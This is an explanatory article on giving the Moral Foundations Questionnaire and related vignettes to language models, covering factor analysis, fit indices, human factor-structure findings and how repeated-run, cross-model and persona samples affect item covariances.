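# The Moral Foundations Questionnaire in language models: factor structure, agreement with moral judgments, and response to personas

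## What the Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks and what factor analysis does

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is a survey from moral psychology that uses a person's ratings of a few dozen short statements to score them on five kinds of moral concern, or six in its second edition. The psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek wrote the 30-item version that most studies use. Researchers now also give the questionnaire to large language models. In an early example, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM each question 50 times and used each model's most common answer as its response.

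A model's score on the questionnaire has a clear meaning only if the questionnaire measures something similar in models and in people. Judging whether it does requires knowing the theory behind the items, their format, and factor analysis, the statistical method psychologists use to check whether items measure the same trait.

### Moral foundations theory

Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004, after reviewing work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology. They suggested that people everywhere share a small number of moral intuitions, meaning quick reactions of approval or disapproval that come before any reasoning, and that each culture builds its own morality on top of them. The theory calls these intuitions foundations. The original five are:

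- care, the concern with suffering and cruelty;
- fairness, the concern with cheating, justice and equal treatment;
- loyalty, the concern with standing by one's group;
- authority, the concern with respect for legitimate superiors and for tradition;
- purity, which some authors call sanctity, the concern with contamination and degradation of body or spirit.

Moral foundations theory proposes an origin for each foundation. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a summary in which care grew out of the need to protect children and appears as compassion, while purity grew out of the need to avoid infectious disease and appears as disgust.

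Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. People weigh the foundations differently, and the best-known difference is political. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more evenly.

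Haidt, Graham and their co-authors never meant the list of five foundations to be final, and they have repeatedly invited proposals for more. Two of those proposals are easy to confuse because each brings the total to six.

### The MFQ-30

The original questionnaire, the MFQ-30, has two halves. The first has 15 relevance items. Each names a consideration, such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally", and the respondent rates how relevant it is to deciding right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). The second has 15 agreement items, which some papers call judgment items. Each is a moral statement, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", and the respondent rates it from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Neither scale has a middle option.

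Each foundation gets three items from each half. The scoring sheet that Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) attached to the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* tells respondents to add up the six answers, which gives a total from 0 to 30. Suppose someone answers the care items like this:

| Care item | Half | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered emotionally | relevance | 4 |
| Someone cared for the weak or vulnerable | relevance | 4 |
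| Someone was cruel | relevance | 5 |
| Compassion is the most crucial virtue | agreement | 3 |
| Hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst acts | agreement | 4 |
| Killing a human being can never be right | agreement | 1 |

The care score is 21 out of 30. Many papers report the mean instead, here 3.5 out of 5. On the scoring sheet, the average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. The made-up respondent's care score is close to that average, but it combines 13 of 15 possible points on the relevance items with only 8 of 15 on the agreement items. The two can differ because a person can think cruelty matters a great deal and still reject an absolute ban on killing.

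The printed form has 32 items, including two attention checks that do not count toward any score. One asks how relevant it is to right and wrong whether someone was good at math. The other asks for agreement that it is better to do good than to do bad. In a survey of 510 Americans, Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues (2015), in *Moral foundations vignettes*, dropped the 94 who called math ability very or extremely relevant or who disagreed that doing good is better. Political ideology and party identification correlated at .62 among those who passed both checks and at .21 among those who failed at least one, as expected if the second group were answering carelessly.

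No item on the MFQ-30 is reverse-scored, so a respondent who answers 5 to everything scores 30 on every foundation. Of the two check items, only the math item detects this pattern.

### The MFQ-2 and the vignettes

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) developed the second edition, the MFQ-2, from a new pool of items. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, they began with 116 candidate statements, cut them down over three rounds of surveys in five countries, and chose the final 36 using data from 3,902 people in 19 other countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that supplies most psychological data.) They dropped the relevance format because relevance items had lowered the scales' internal consistency and some researchers had been giving only that half of the questionnaire. Every MFQ-2 item is a statement that the respondent rates from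 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well), and a foundation's score is the mean of its six items. The 36 items include no attention checks, so anyone who gives the MFQ-2 has to add some.

The larger change is that Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality is the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes. One of its items is that society would have fewer problems if people had the same income. Proportionality is the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution, and one of its items is that harder workers should end up with more money. Someone can score high or low on both. Across the 19 countries, the two scores correlated at .21 on average, from about zero in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. Equality scores are higher among people on the left and proportionality scores are higher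 among people on the right, so the old fairness score combined two intuitions that matter for any study of political difference.

Both questionnaires cover general principles, while the Moral Foundations Vignettes describe specific cases. Clifford and colleagues wrote short scenes that all begin with "You see". Of these, 116 show someone violating one foundation, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers or a woman refusing to stand when the judge walks in. The other 16 are controls that show odd but harmless behavior, such as drinking a cup of coffee with a spoon. Respondents rate each scene from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

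To check that each scene violated the intended foundation, the researchers also asked about 30 people per scene why the act was wrong. They kept a scene only if at least 60% picked the intended foundation and fewer than 20% picked any single other one. Average wrongness ratings ranged from 2.0 for the loyalty scenes to 2.8 for the purity scenes, compared with 0.2 for the controls. Because the loyalty scenes are milder, a low loyalty rating from a language model means little without the human ratings of the same scenes for comparison.

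| | MFQ-30 | MFQ-2 | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored items | 30 | 36 | 116, plus 16 controls |
| What the respondent rates | relevance of considerations; agreement with statements | how well a statement describes oneself | wrongness of an act |
| Scale | 0 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 |
| Care, loyalty, authority, purity | yes | yes | yes |
| Fairness | one foundation | equality and proportionality | one foundation, mostly cheating |
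| Liberty | no | no | yes |

The same number means different things on the three scales. A 3 is slightly above the midpoint of the MFQ-30's scale and at the midpoint of the MFQ-2's, while on the vignettes it means "very wrong".

### Six foundations, but which six?

The last row of the table, liberty, is a common source of error. Around 2012, Haidt and others separately proposed liberty, the resentment of domination and coercion, as a sixth foundation. The vignettes include 17 liberty scenes, such as a man telling his girlfriend that she must convert to his religion, but neither questionnaire has a liberty scale. Atari and colleagues list liberty among the "candidate foundations" that do not yet have a cross-culturally valid measure, along with honor, honesty, ownership and efficiency. The MFQ-2 also has six foundations, but its sixth comes from dividing fairness, not from adding liberty as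 the vignettes do.

Papers on language models often mix up the two lists. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ-2 to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models but described its six dimensions as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, which is the vignettes' list. Abdulhai and colleagues used the MFQ-30 and list its five factors correctly in the body of their paper, but their abstract includes liberty as one of the "five factors". Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, counts liberty as the theory's sixth foundation but correctly describes the MFQ-2 as splitting fairness.

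If Münker compared the models' answers with human answers item by item, wrong labels on the six dimensions do not affect the comparison. They can mislead people who reuse the scores, however. Nobody can compute a liberty score from MFQ-2 answers, so a reader who finds one needs to know which items went into it before comparing it with anything.

### From correlations to factors

Haidt and Joseph drew the moral foundations from other people's research on evolution and culture. Factor analysis came later, as a way to test whether answers to a questionnaire fall into the groups that the theory predicts. Because the theory came first, data could have contradicted it, and still can. Abdulhai and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the theory provides a factor analysis of moral judgment, as is Kirgis (2025), who also treats the theory as a factor analysis in *Differences in the Moral Foundations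 of Large Language Models*.

Thirty items have 435 pairwise correlations. Researchers use factor analysis to try to explain these correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. If six care items all depend on how much a person cares about suffering, people who rate one high will tend to rate the others high. Among people who care equally about suffering, ratings of the six items should be uncorrelated.

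Written for all items at once, the model is

x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of one respondent's answers, each expressed as a difference from the item's average. ξ (xi) is the respondent's levels on the factors, of which the MFQ-30 has five. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings, with one row per item and one column per factor. A loading is how much an answer changes when the factor rises by one unit. ε (epsilon) is everything else that affected each answer, including the item's specific content, the respondent's mood, and chance.

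We never observe ξ. The model is testable anyway, because it restricts how the answers can vary together. If ε is unrelated to the factors, the cross terms drop out when we work out the covariances of x (a covariance is a correlation before rescaling for each item's spread), and what remains is

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

Σ (sigma) is the table of variances and covariances among items that the model implies. Φ (phi) holds the variances and covariances of the factors, and Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped. Θ (theta) holds the variances of the leftover terms. Researchers normally set its other entries to zero, which assumes that two items have nothing in common beyond the factors. A nonzero entry allows two items to share something else, such as similar wording.

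For example, if items and factors have a variance of 1, their covariances are correlations. If two care items load .7 and .6 on the care factor, the model implies that they correlate at .7 × .6 = .42. If the second item instead loads .6 on a fairness factor, and care and fairness correlate at .5, the implied correlation is .7 × .5 × .6 = .21. Fitting the model means finding the loadings and factor correlations that bring Σ as close as possible to the covariances in the data.

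### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher lets every item load on every factor and examines the resulting loadings, which depend on the number of factors and the rotation chosen. A common aid in choosing the number of factors is parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that stand out more strongly than those found in random data with the same sample size. For any invertible matrix T, the loadings ΛT and the factors T⁻¹ξ reproduce the data exactly as well as Λ and ξ, so the data alone do not determine the loadings. Researchers therefore pick a rotation that makes the loadings easy to interpret, ideally with each item loading strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. Oblique rotations let the factors correlate, as moral concerns plausibly do.

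Clifford and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis on the wrongness ratings for their 116 moral scenes. Parallel analysis suggested nine factors. After an oblique rotation, seven were interpretable, with one each for authority, loyalty, fairness, liberty and purity, and two for care. One care factor covered emotional harm, and the other covered mainly physical harm to animals. The researchers set aside the other two factors as not meaningful. The results broadly supported the theory.

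In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which item belongs to which factor and fixes all other loadings at zero. The MFQ-30's five-factor model then has 70 quantities to estimate (30 loadings, 30 leftover variances and 10 correlations between factors), which must account for 465 observed variances and covariances. The difference, 395, is the model's degrees of freedom (df), the number of ways the model could turn out wrong. Exploratory structural equation modeling is a hybrid method that also allows items to have small loadings on the other factors but still produces the fit statistics of a confirmatory analysis.

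### Fit indices and their cut-offs

The basic measure of misfit is chi-square (χ²), which grows with the distance between the covariances the model implies and those observed. It also grows with sample size, so in a large survey even a trivial error looks serious. Researchers therefore report indices that adjust for sample size.

RMSEA, the root-mean-square error of approximation, is the misfit per degree of freedom, corrected for sample size N:

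RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

or zero if χ² is smaller than df. In their confirmatory analysis of the vignettes, Clifford and colleagues divided care into three kinds of harm, which gave eight factors, and obtained χ² = 12,616.71 with 6,526 degrees of freedom from 416 respondents. The formula gives .047. By the usual convention, .06 or less is good and anything up to about .08 is tolerable.

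The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no two items correlate. It is one minus the ratio of the model's excess misfit (χ² − df) to the baseline's. A CFI of .95, the usual threshold for good fit, means that the model removes 95% of the baseline's excess misfit. An older, more lenient threshold is .90.

The standardized root-mean-square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between a correlation in the data and the correlation the model predicts. The usual upper limit is .08.

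The indices can disagree. When Atari and colleagues fitted the six-factor model of the MFQ-2 as a confirmatory analysis across their 19 countries, RMSEA was .052 and SRMR .070, both acceptable, but CFI was .896, just short of even the lenient mark. They judged that the model fitted well. The hybrid method, applied to everyone pooled together, gave a CFI of .979. And good overall fit does not guarantee that each item sits where it should. In that same hybrid analysis, the loyalty item about sports teams loaded .10 on loyalty and .36 on authority. (For the MFQ-30 the fit of the five-factor model in people is itself in doubt, and Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, improved it greatly by modeling relevance and agreement items as two kinds.)

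### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

Many papers on language models report no factor analysis, only Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items of one scale move together. For k items with an average correlation of r̄,

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

in its standardized form. The conventional minimum is .70, and a six-item scale gets there with an average correlation of just .28.

Alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. If the three relevance items for care correlate at .7 with each other, the three agreement items do the same, and the two sets are uncorrelated, then six of the fifteen pairs correlate at .7 and nine at zero. The average correlation is .28 and alpha is exactly .70, which is high enough to pass even though the two halves of the scale are unrelated.

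Alpha also underestimates reliability when items load unequally on their factor, so Atari and colleagues preferred omega, a related coefficient that takes the loadings into account. Omega for the MFQ-2 ranged from .73 to .95 across countries and foundations.

### Principal components are not factors

Researchers often use principal component analysis in place of factor analysis, and the printed results look alike. In the factor model, answers depend on factors plus a leftover term. A principal component is instead computed from the answers, as a weighted sum with weights chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible. Principal component analysis has no leftover term, so its components mix variance specific to one item with variance that items share.

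Principal component analysis makes the structure look stronger than it is. If six items each load .50 on one factor, they correlate with each other at .25, but their loadings on the first principal component are .61. Worse, the method yields components from any data, even random numbers, and it includes no model of the covariances that could be tested and rejected.

Components are still useful for plotting how respondents differ. Kirgis had 21 models from six companies, released between 2023 and 2025, rate the 116 moral vignettes and plotted the models on the first two components. The horizontal axis mainly reflected differences over loyalty, and the vertical axis contrasted purity with fairness and liberty. The plot shows fairly well how those models differ, but testing whether moral foundations underlie their answers would require a factor model and enough respondents to fit it.

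### Three tests for language models

Researchers can use these instruments and methods to test whether a language model's answers group into the five or six factors that the theory predicts. They can also test whether a model that rates a concern as highly relevant to right and wrong also judges concrete violations of it harshly, and whether prompting the model to answer as a liberal, a conservative or some other kind of person shifts its scores in line with the differences between such people's scores.

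## The structure the questionnaire shows in people

People's answers to the MFQ-30 fit the five-factor model poorly by the usual standards, although they fit models with one or two factors even worse. A poor fit alone therefore does not distinguish a language model's answers from people's. To judge a language model's answers, we need to know how far and in which ways human answers depart from the theory.

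### The original evidence and later attempts to repeat it

The first large test, in *Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011), used answers from 34,476 people, mostly in Western countries, who had volunteered on the researchers' website, YourMorals.org. Among models with one to six factors, the model with five correlated factors fitted best. In the American sample of 26,014 people, it had an RMSEA of .048, which indicates good fit, but a CFI of .824, which is below even the lenient threshold of .90.

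The two indices disagree because the items correlate only weakly, so CFI's baseline, which assumes uncorrelated items, already fits the data fairly well. The American figures imply that this baseline has an RMSEA of about .11. Some psychologists disregard CFI whenever the baseline's RMSEA is below .158. Others reply that a low CFI still has causes and that researchers should look for them. Later studies did find causes, which favors the second view.

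Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, collected fit figures from studies that tested the five-factor model on new samples. Its CFI was .829 in a New Zealand national sample of 3,994 people, .749 in a Finnish sample of 874, and .681 among 478 South Korean students. The five-factor model still fit better than the other models those researchers tried. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, obtained a CFI of .77 in Britain. When they added nine liberty items, three factors described the answers better than six. They called these factors traditionalism, compassion and liberty, and the first two look much like the binding and individualizing groups.

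*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz, 2019) reports the most favorable result. Across 30 societies, the five-factor model had a CFI of .940 in both the Western and the non-Western samples. But the analysis included only the 15 relevance items, so the model had 105 correlations to explain instead of 435, which may account for some of the improvement. The rest of the improvement suggests that fit worsens when researchers combine the two halves of the questionnaire.

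### Relevance and agreement items

People differ in how they use a response format as well as in what they value. One person may call many considerations "extremely relevant" while rarely agreeing strongly with a blunt moral statement. Such differences would make relevance items correlate with each other, and agreement items with each other, for reasons unrelated to the foundations.

Suppose a care item and a purity item, both in the relevance format, each load .6 on their own foundation, and the two foundations correlate at .3. The five-factor model implies that the items correlate at .6 × .3 × .6 = .11. If both items also load .4 on a separate relevance factor, their correlation rises by .4 × .4 = .16, to .27. If we then replace the purity item with an agreement item that has the same purity loading, the correlation drops back to .11. The five-factor model has only one care–purity correlation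 to account for both numbers, so it can match them only by distorting the loadings.

The remedy is to give each item two loadings, one on its foundation and one on a factor for its format. Wormley and colleagues fitted a bifactor model of this kind to five samples totaling 464,229 people and found much better fit. The change also altered how strongly the foundations correlated with various attitudes and with moral decisions. An earlier conference abstract, *You Are Measuring Moral Foundations Wrong, and It Makes a Big Difference* (Wormley, Grimm and colleagues, 2022), reported that the change matters a good deal for predicting political attitudes.

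Zakharin and Bates tested the same idea in five samples, 11,496 people in all. The table gives CFI for three of their models.

| Sample | People | Five factors | Five factors plus two format factors | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK students and local residents | 2,039 after screening | .724 | .839 | .964 |
| YourMorals.org visitors | 7,130 | .813 | .877 | .971 |
| US online workers, 2014 | 1,052 | .816 | .875 | .964 |
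| US online workers, 2018 | 591 | .801 | .871 | .969 |
| Chinese students | 452 | .607 | .794 | .932 |

Format factors improved the fit in every sample, by .06 in two of them and by .19 in China, but the fit stayed below .90 in all of them. Nobody has established what the format factors represent. They might reflect habits of using a scale, or a real difference between thinking a concern matters and holding a particular opinion about it. Wormley and colleagues leave the question open and recommend keeping the relevance items and modeling their format, whereas the MFQ-2's developers dropped those items.

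### The seven-foundation model

To get from the fourth column to the fifth, Zakharin and Bates split their UK sample at random, built a model in one half and checked it in the other. Starting from five foundations and two format factors, they made four additions:

1. Binding and individualizing factors that act directly on the items raised CFI from .843 to .901.
2. Two more foundations raised it to .918.
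3. A left–right factor, which pushes care and fairness items one way and authority and purity items the other, raised it to .950.
4. A general factor with only positive loadings raised it to .963.

In the other half of the sample, the finished model had a CFI of .956 and an RMSEA of .036.

Care and fairness each kept all six of their items. The binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) split. Loyalty to country separated from loyalty to family and community, and was grouped with an authority item about a soldier obeying orders. Two purity items, on chastity and on what God would approve of, joined an authority item about the roles of men and women to form a factor the researchers called sanctity. The other purity items, about disgusting or unnatural acts, stayed together, and the remaining authority items concerned hierarchy.

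The general factor is the hardest to interpret. A high score on it may mean that a person cares more about morality of every kind, or that they tend to agree with whatever they read (acquiescence). The MFQ-30 has no reverse-scored items, so researchers cannot separate the two from its answers.

The evidence for seven foundations in particular is weaker than the evidence for format factors and for the two broad groups. The final model uses 13 factors to explain 30 items: seven foundations, two groups, two formats and two general factors. Leaving aside the items' averages, it estimates 202 quantities, compared with 70 in the five-factor model. Zakharin and Bates re-estimated those quantities in each new sample, and some of them changed. A model that flexible would probably fit fairly well even if some of its parts were wrong. The two extra foundations also raised CFI by only .02 to .04 in each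 sample, although the size of any one gain depends on what is already in the model.

### A shorter questionnaire in Dutch

Shortening the questionnaire makes the fit worse. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave a 20-item Dutch version to 1,496 students in Ghent. The fairness and purity factors correlated so highly that the five-factor model did not converge, meaning that the software could not find a stable set of estimates. The best alternative had three factors: care with fairness, loyalty with authority, and purity alone. Its CFI was .720 and its RMSEA was .081. The two-factor model had a CFI of .650, and the one-factor model had a CFI of .520.

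Alphas ranged from .41 to .53. With four items per foundation instead of six, alphas should be lower, but length explains only part of the gap. The alpha for care, .47, implies an average correlation of .18 among the four items, and six items with that average correlation would still reach only .57. On the website for his book The Righteous Mind, Haidt wrote that he and his colleagues will not endorse a version shorter than 20 items, so a study that gives a language model fewer items is using a form they do not endorse.

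The same students also answered the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, which asks how much money a person would want to violate each foundation, for instance by kicking a dog hard in the head. The scale mostly measured a general unwillingness to do wrong for money. The five-factor model fit decently, with a CFI of .940, but a single-factor model had a CFI of .900, and the factors in the three-factor model correlated at .71 to .84.

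### Six factors in the MFQ-2

All 36 MFQ-2 items share one format, so the MFQ-2 avoids the format problem. It also fits better, with the CFIs of .896 and .979 given earlier. But Atari and colleagues started with 50 items, discarded 14 that loaded on more than one factor, and then calculated both CFIs from the same answers they had used to choose the items. This tends to make the fit look better than it is, so results from new samples deserve more weight.

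Purity fits the factor structure least well. Three of its six items load below .30 on the purity factor, and one of them, about treating the body as a temple, loads higher on authority (.37) than on purity (.21). The items on chastity (.84) and virginity until marriage (.79) load most strongly, so the factor is largely about sex. Purity scores are also hard to compare across countries. People with the same level of purity should give an item the same average answer wherever they live, but after accounting for the level of purity, the researchers found that about 40% of the purity item averages they checked differed between countries, above their limit of 25%. The other five foundations stayed within that limit.

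The data also did not point specifically to six factors. In their supplement, Atari and colleagues report parallel analyses from an earlier stage, with 73 candidate items and respondents in India, the United States and Iran. These analyses suggested five to seven factors, depending on the settings. The researchers specified six, the number in their theory.

*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) provides an independent test by re-analyzing MFQ-2 answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at one university in Ghana.

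| Model | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six factors | .980 | .043 | .052 |
| Six factors under two broad groups | .978 | .044 | .053 |
| Two factors | .958 | .060 | .063 |
| One factor | .956 | .062 | .064 |

Six factors fit best, by a clear margin on RMSEA. But the one-factor model also had a CFI above .95, so a researcher who tried only that model might have concluded that morality in Ghana has a single dimension. The CFI values are high partly because of the estimation method, which treats answers as ordered categories and tends to give a higher CFI than maximum likelihood does for the same degree of misfit. CFIs from the two methods should therefore not be compared.

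### Two clear groups and five blurred foundations

A Norwegian sample shows most plainly how the two broad groups can stand out when the five foundations do not. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used it as the human reference for their work on language models. It consists of 1,282 members of a web panel who took the questionnaire in 2021. The foundation totals correlate as follows:

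| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | | | | | .62 |
| Fairness | .61 | | | | .64 |
| Loyalty | .37 | .30 | | | .71 |
| Authority | .18 | .08 | .67 | | .68 |
| Purity | .32 | .22 | .64 | .65 | .72 |

Care and fairness correlate at .61, and the binding foundations correlate with one another at .64 to .67. Correlations between the two groups are much lower, from .08 to .37.

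Whether there are five foundations depends on a different comparison. Loyalty items should correlate more with each other than with authority items. The table lets us estimate both figures if we treat all items as having the same spread. Solving the formula for alpha, the average correlation among six items is

r̄ = α / (6 − 5α)

For loyalty, this is .71 / 2.45 = .29, and for authority it is .26. The total of six standardized items has a variance of 6 + 30r̄, and 36 pairs of items link one foundation to another. So if two totals correlate at R, their items correlate on average at

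R × √[(6 + 30r̄₁)(6 + 30r̄₂)] / 36

For loyalty and authority, this gives .67 × √(14.7 × 13.8) / 36 = .27, so an authority item is about as closely related to the loyalty items as to the other authority items. The individualizing foundations, care and fairness, are no more distinct. On average, care items correlate with each other at .21, fairness items with each other at .23, and care items with fairness items at .21. Correlations between individualizing and binding items average only .03 to .14.

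A factor analysis of these answers would easily find two groups but could not easily separate five factors. Dividing the correlation between two totals by the square root of the product of their alphas estimates how the underlying traits would correlate without measurement error. This estimate is .97 for care and fairness and .96 for loyalty and authority. Both figures are probably too high, because alpha tends to understate reliability, but they show how little neighboring foundations differ.

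The items for the binding foundations hardly separate, but merging these foundations would still hide differences in how they relate to the other foundations. If loyalty and authority measured the same concern, care should correlate about equally with both. It correlates at .37 with loyalty and .18 with authority, a gap much too large to be chance in a sample of 1,282. Fairness shows a similar gap, at .30 and .08.

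The two-group pattern also varies across countries. Atari and colleagues used network analysis, which groups foundations by how strongly they are connected after accounting for all the others. In American MFQ-30 data from 262,629 people, care and fairness formed one cluster and the binding foundations another, with almost no connections between the two. In MFQ-2 data from 19 countries, only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru showed two clusters, and Peru's paired equality with purity. The other 16 countries showed one cluster. In Ghana, Wild and colleagues found that the individualizing and binding factors were almost indistinguishable, with a correlation of .97.

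### What a fair test requires

These results rule out judging a language model by a fixed cut-off. A CFI of .95 for the five-factor MFQ-30 is a standard that people do not meet, and in Ghana a one-factor model of the MFQ-2 passed it. The fair standard is a matched human sample: people who answered the same version of the questionnaire, in the same language, and passed the same attention checks. The population matters too, because the five-factor model's CFI was .82 among American online workers and .61 among Chinese students. The researcher should analyze both data sets with the same estimation method, and should fit the same models to each:

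- one general factor;
- two factors, individualizing and binding;
- five factors for the MFQ-30, or six for the MFQ-2;
- for the MFQ-30, five factors plus relevance and agreement factors.

To pass, the language model should give answers that fit the theory's factor model no worse than the human answers do. Fit varies from sample to sample, so the human figure needs a range around it. One way to estimate that range is to draw many random subsamples from the human data, each as large as the language model's data set, and fit the factor model to each one.

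The theory's five-factor model should also fit better than the alternatives by about as much as it does in people. Among the American workers surveyed in 2014, Zakharin and Bates found a CFI of .816 for five factors and .746 for two. If a language model's answers gave .82 for five factors and .81 for two, the five-factor fit would match the human one, but the answers would be much weaker evidence of five foundations. A five-factor CFI of .99 would also differ from human results, since no human sample has come near it on the MFQ-30.

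A language model could reproduce all five Norwegian means without its answers having any of the correlations in the table. Andersen and Dichas could compare only the means, because they put each item to their models in a separate conversation, so there was no link between one answer and the next.

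## Deciding what counts as a respondent

Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another. In a survey of people, each respondent is a person, but it is unclear whether a language model should count as one respondent or many. A researcher can run one model a thousand times, run many models once each, or tell one model to answer as many different people. Each method produces a table with respondents in the rows and items in the columns. Statistical software will accept any of these tables, but they contain different kinds of variation, and some cannot produce factors regardless of the model's properties.

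### Three kinds of sample

A repeated-run sample comes from giving one model the same questionnaire many times. The answers can differ because a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely words, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Researchers who treat runs as respondents assume that each run resembles a member of a population. A factor would then be a pattern of answers that rise and fall together across one model's runs.

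In a cross-model sample, each respondent is a different model, so a factor would be a dimension along which training has made models differ, which need not be a moral one. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires, including the MFQ-30. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and it partly reflected how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily experiences.

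In a persona sample, each respondent is the same model told to answer as a different person. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) used 100 short descriptions of people, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practices yoga every day. A factor in such a sample would describe how the model represents differences among people, but it would also depend on which people the researcher chose to describe.

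### Where covariance comes from

Let Xi and Xj be the answers to two items in a persona sample. The law of total covariance splits their covariance into two parts:

Cov(Xi, Xj) = E[Cov(Xi, Xj | persona)] + Cov(E[Xi | persona], E[Xj | persona])

The first part is the within-persona covariance, averaged over personas. It is positive if, in runs where a persona gives an unusually high answer to one item, it also tends to give an unusually high answer to the other. The second part is the between-persona covariance, which is positive if personas with a high average answer on one item also tend to have a high average on the other.

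Many researchers ask each item in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The answers are then sampled independently given the persona, so the within-persona covariance between any two of them is zero.

If every run also uses the same prompt, there is at most one persona. Each item's expected answer is then the same in every run, so the between-persona covariance is zero too. In the factor model's equation, Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ, the term containing the loadings, ΛΦΛᵀ, explains none of the variance, and all of it goes into the residual term, Θ.

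This would happen even if a model imitated a human population perfectly on every item. Shuffling each column of the 1,282 Norwegians' answers separately would put one person's answer about cruelty in the same row as another's answer about loyalty. Every item would keep its mean and spread, but the correlations between items would disappear. Asking each item in a fresh conversation has the same effect.

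Andersen and Dichas ran into this problem. For each item, they recorded the model's probability of giving each possible answer. When they tried to simulate respondents by drawing answers from those probabilities, the covariances between items were close to zero. They acknowledge that their procedure could not test the Norwegian correlation pattern. Any other model would have produced the same near-zero covariances, so the result is not evidence against the models they tested.

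A five-factor model can reproduce the uncorrelated items in such data perfectly by setting every loading to zero, so in a large sample RMSEA and SRMR come out close to zero, which normally indicates excellent fit. CFI is uninformative because it measures improvement over a baseline of uncorrelated items, and that baseline already fits. Readers of a study of repeated runs therefore need to check the loadings and whether the language model answered the items in one conversation.

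### Two personas give one dimension

With several personas, the between-persona covariance no longer has to be zero. Suppose a researcher runs a liberal persona and a conservative persona equally often. The liberal persona averages 4.5 on a care item and 2 on a loyalty item, and the conservative persona averages 3.5 and 4. The overall means are then 4 for care and 3 for loyalty.

| Persona | Care | Loyalty | Care minus 4 | Loyalty minus 3 | Product |
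|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Conservative | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The covariance is the average of the products, −0.5.

By the same calculation, the covariance between any two of the 30 items is half the gap between the personas on one item times half the gap on the other. A one-factor model implies exactly this pattern, with half the gap as each item's loading. So a factor analysis of these answers would find one factor, and the one-factor model would fit perfectly apart from sampling error, whether the language model distinguishes five moral concerns or only one.

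K personas vary around their common mean in at most K − 1 dimensions. Each persona's averages form a point in a space with one axis per item, and two points always lie on a line, three in a plane, and so on. Five factors therefore require at least six personas. Six may not be enough, because a persona may add no dimension. For example, a moderate persona halfway between the liberal and the conservative lies on the line between them.

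The choice of personas can reverse the sign of a correlation even when the model stays the same. If we add a third persona to the example, one that rates both care and loyalty at 5, the covariance changes from −0.50 to +0.11. If we instead keep the original two but run nine liberals for every conservative, the covariance is −0.18. A researcher who wants to compare a persona sample with people should base the descriptions on the members of a real survey sample, in the same proportions.

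Even then, fresh conversations remove the covariance within each camp. In the Norwegian sample, care and loyalty correlate at +.37. Suppose, as in the example, that Norwegians on the left score higher on care and those on the right score higher on loyalty. This difference would push the correlation down, so it can be positive overall only if, within the camps, people who score high on care also tend to score high on loyalty. Without that tendency, a model that matched both camps perfectly on each item would still give a negative correlation where people give a positive one.

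Researchers can deal with this by comparing the model's between-persona covariances with the covariances among the averages of matching human groups, or by writing descriptions so detailed that people who fit the same description would hardly differ.

### Asking all the items in one conversation

When a model answers the whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the text it responds to. The within-persona covariance can then be nonzero, so factors can appear even if every run starts from the same prompt.

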